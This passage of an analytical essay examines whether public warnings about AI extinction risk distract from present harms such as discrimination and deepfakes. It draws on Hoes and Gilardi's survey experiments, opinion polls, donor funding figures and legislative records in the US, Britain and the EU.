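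The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk, answered *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and Price thinks a danger to the whole species should meet at least that standard. Ignoring the danger would therefore require extraordinary confidence that it isn't real. The obvious objection is that people could then demand attention for any absurd danger by making it large enough. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

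This is a good reason not to tell people to stop discussing extinction, but the discussion may still take time and money from work on other harms, and Price accepts that both are limited. He proposes studying present and future dangers together, since rules for AI will have to deal with both.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

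- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer the discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find both premises poorly supported. For example, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

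The reconstruction makes the argument more complicated than it needs to be, however. A critic can drop the claim about investment and say simply that people can worry about only so many things at once, a claim researchers can test.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. For their 2025 paper in *PNAS*, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", they ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to report only the convenient results.

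Each group of participants read different news headlines, which either presented AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity, described immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or stressed AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants about several dangers of AI and compared the groups' answers. If the distraction argument is right about how people think, those who had read about catastrophe should have become less worried about immediate harms.

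The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which stayed high. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, so their concern about immediate harms had plenty of room to fall.

The result is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people worry less about other dangers. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants saw only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. They could also say that both dangers were serious, while a news editor with room for one more front-page story has to choose between them. If stories about extinction replaced stories about biased software for years, readers might gradually forget about the software, and a short experiment wouldn't detect that.

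The polls give some evidence about longer periods. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about extinction in June 2025 than in March, but other worries grew as well. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and worries about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points. Worry about jobs fell, with the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry dropping from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Fear of extinction seems unlikely to have caused that drop, since it didn't crowd out the other worries.

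People have continued to worry about jobs. In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects. In August, McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that young Americans had become more worried that AI would take jobs. In another American survey, YouGov found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, roughly twice the 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race. The campaign against data centres kept winning local votes after the September warnings, which is hard to reconcile with Lennard's fear that talk of the apocalypse would weaken it.

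### Money, expertise and legislative time

The experiments and polls don't show whether donors, experts and legislators neglected present harms. Unlike survey respondents, these people have to choose which harms to address, because grant money or committee time used for one can't be used for another.

The Pulitzer Center's nine AI fellows, who investigate subjects such as surveillance, can receive at most $225,000 in total, while the Tarbell Center has received about $26 million since 2022. This gap doesn't prove that donors diverted money from work on present harms. Given how Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna choose causes, without AI safety they might have given more to malaria prevention or pandemic preparedness than to work on biased algorithms. A donor who cut grants for work on present harms to pay for extinction research would be better evidence.

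A congressional office with a fellow who knows about catastrophic risk and nobody who knows about discrimination will probably hear more about catastrophe. Companies have also cut staff who worked on present harms, but the timing does not always suggest that extinction warnings were the reason. Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams during general job cuts in early 2023, before either of that spring's open letters.

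When ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, they said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on freedom of speech. They also gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI that already cause harm, including fraud and images of child abuse, so the change only partly resembles the narrowing critics feared. Governments were talking less about extinction by then, so warnings about it probably didn't cause the change.

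The legislative record mostly counts against the argument that warnings of extinction distracted from other harms. Congress has passed no law on AI escaping human control, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. In California, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047, including several on deepfakes. Most of the EU's AI Act deals with ordinary products. These examples can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Time was also especially short in September 2026, when legislators had only a few working days for half a dozen proposals on catastrophic risk.

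A law on catastrophe can weaken protection against present harms more directly, by overriding state laws. Depending on its final wording, the main Senate draft could have cancelled state rules on discrimination or chatbots in exchange for a federal rule about disasters. Someone who cares mainly about present harms would have good reason to oppose that bargain, even if the public can worry about both.
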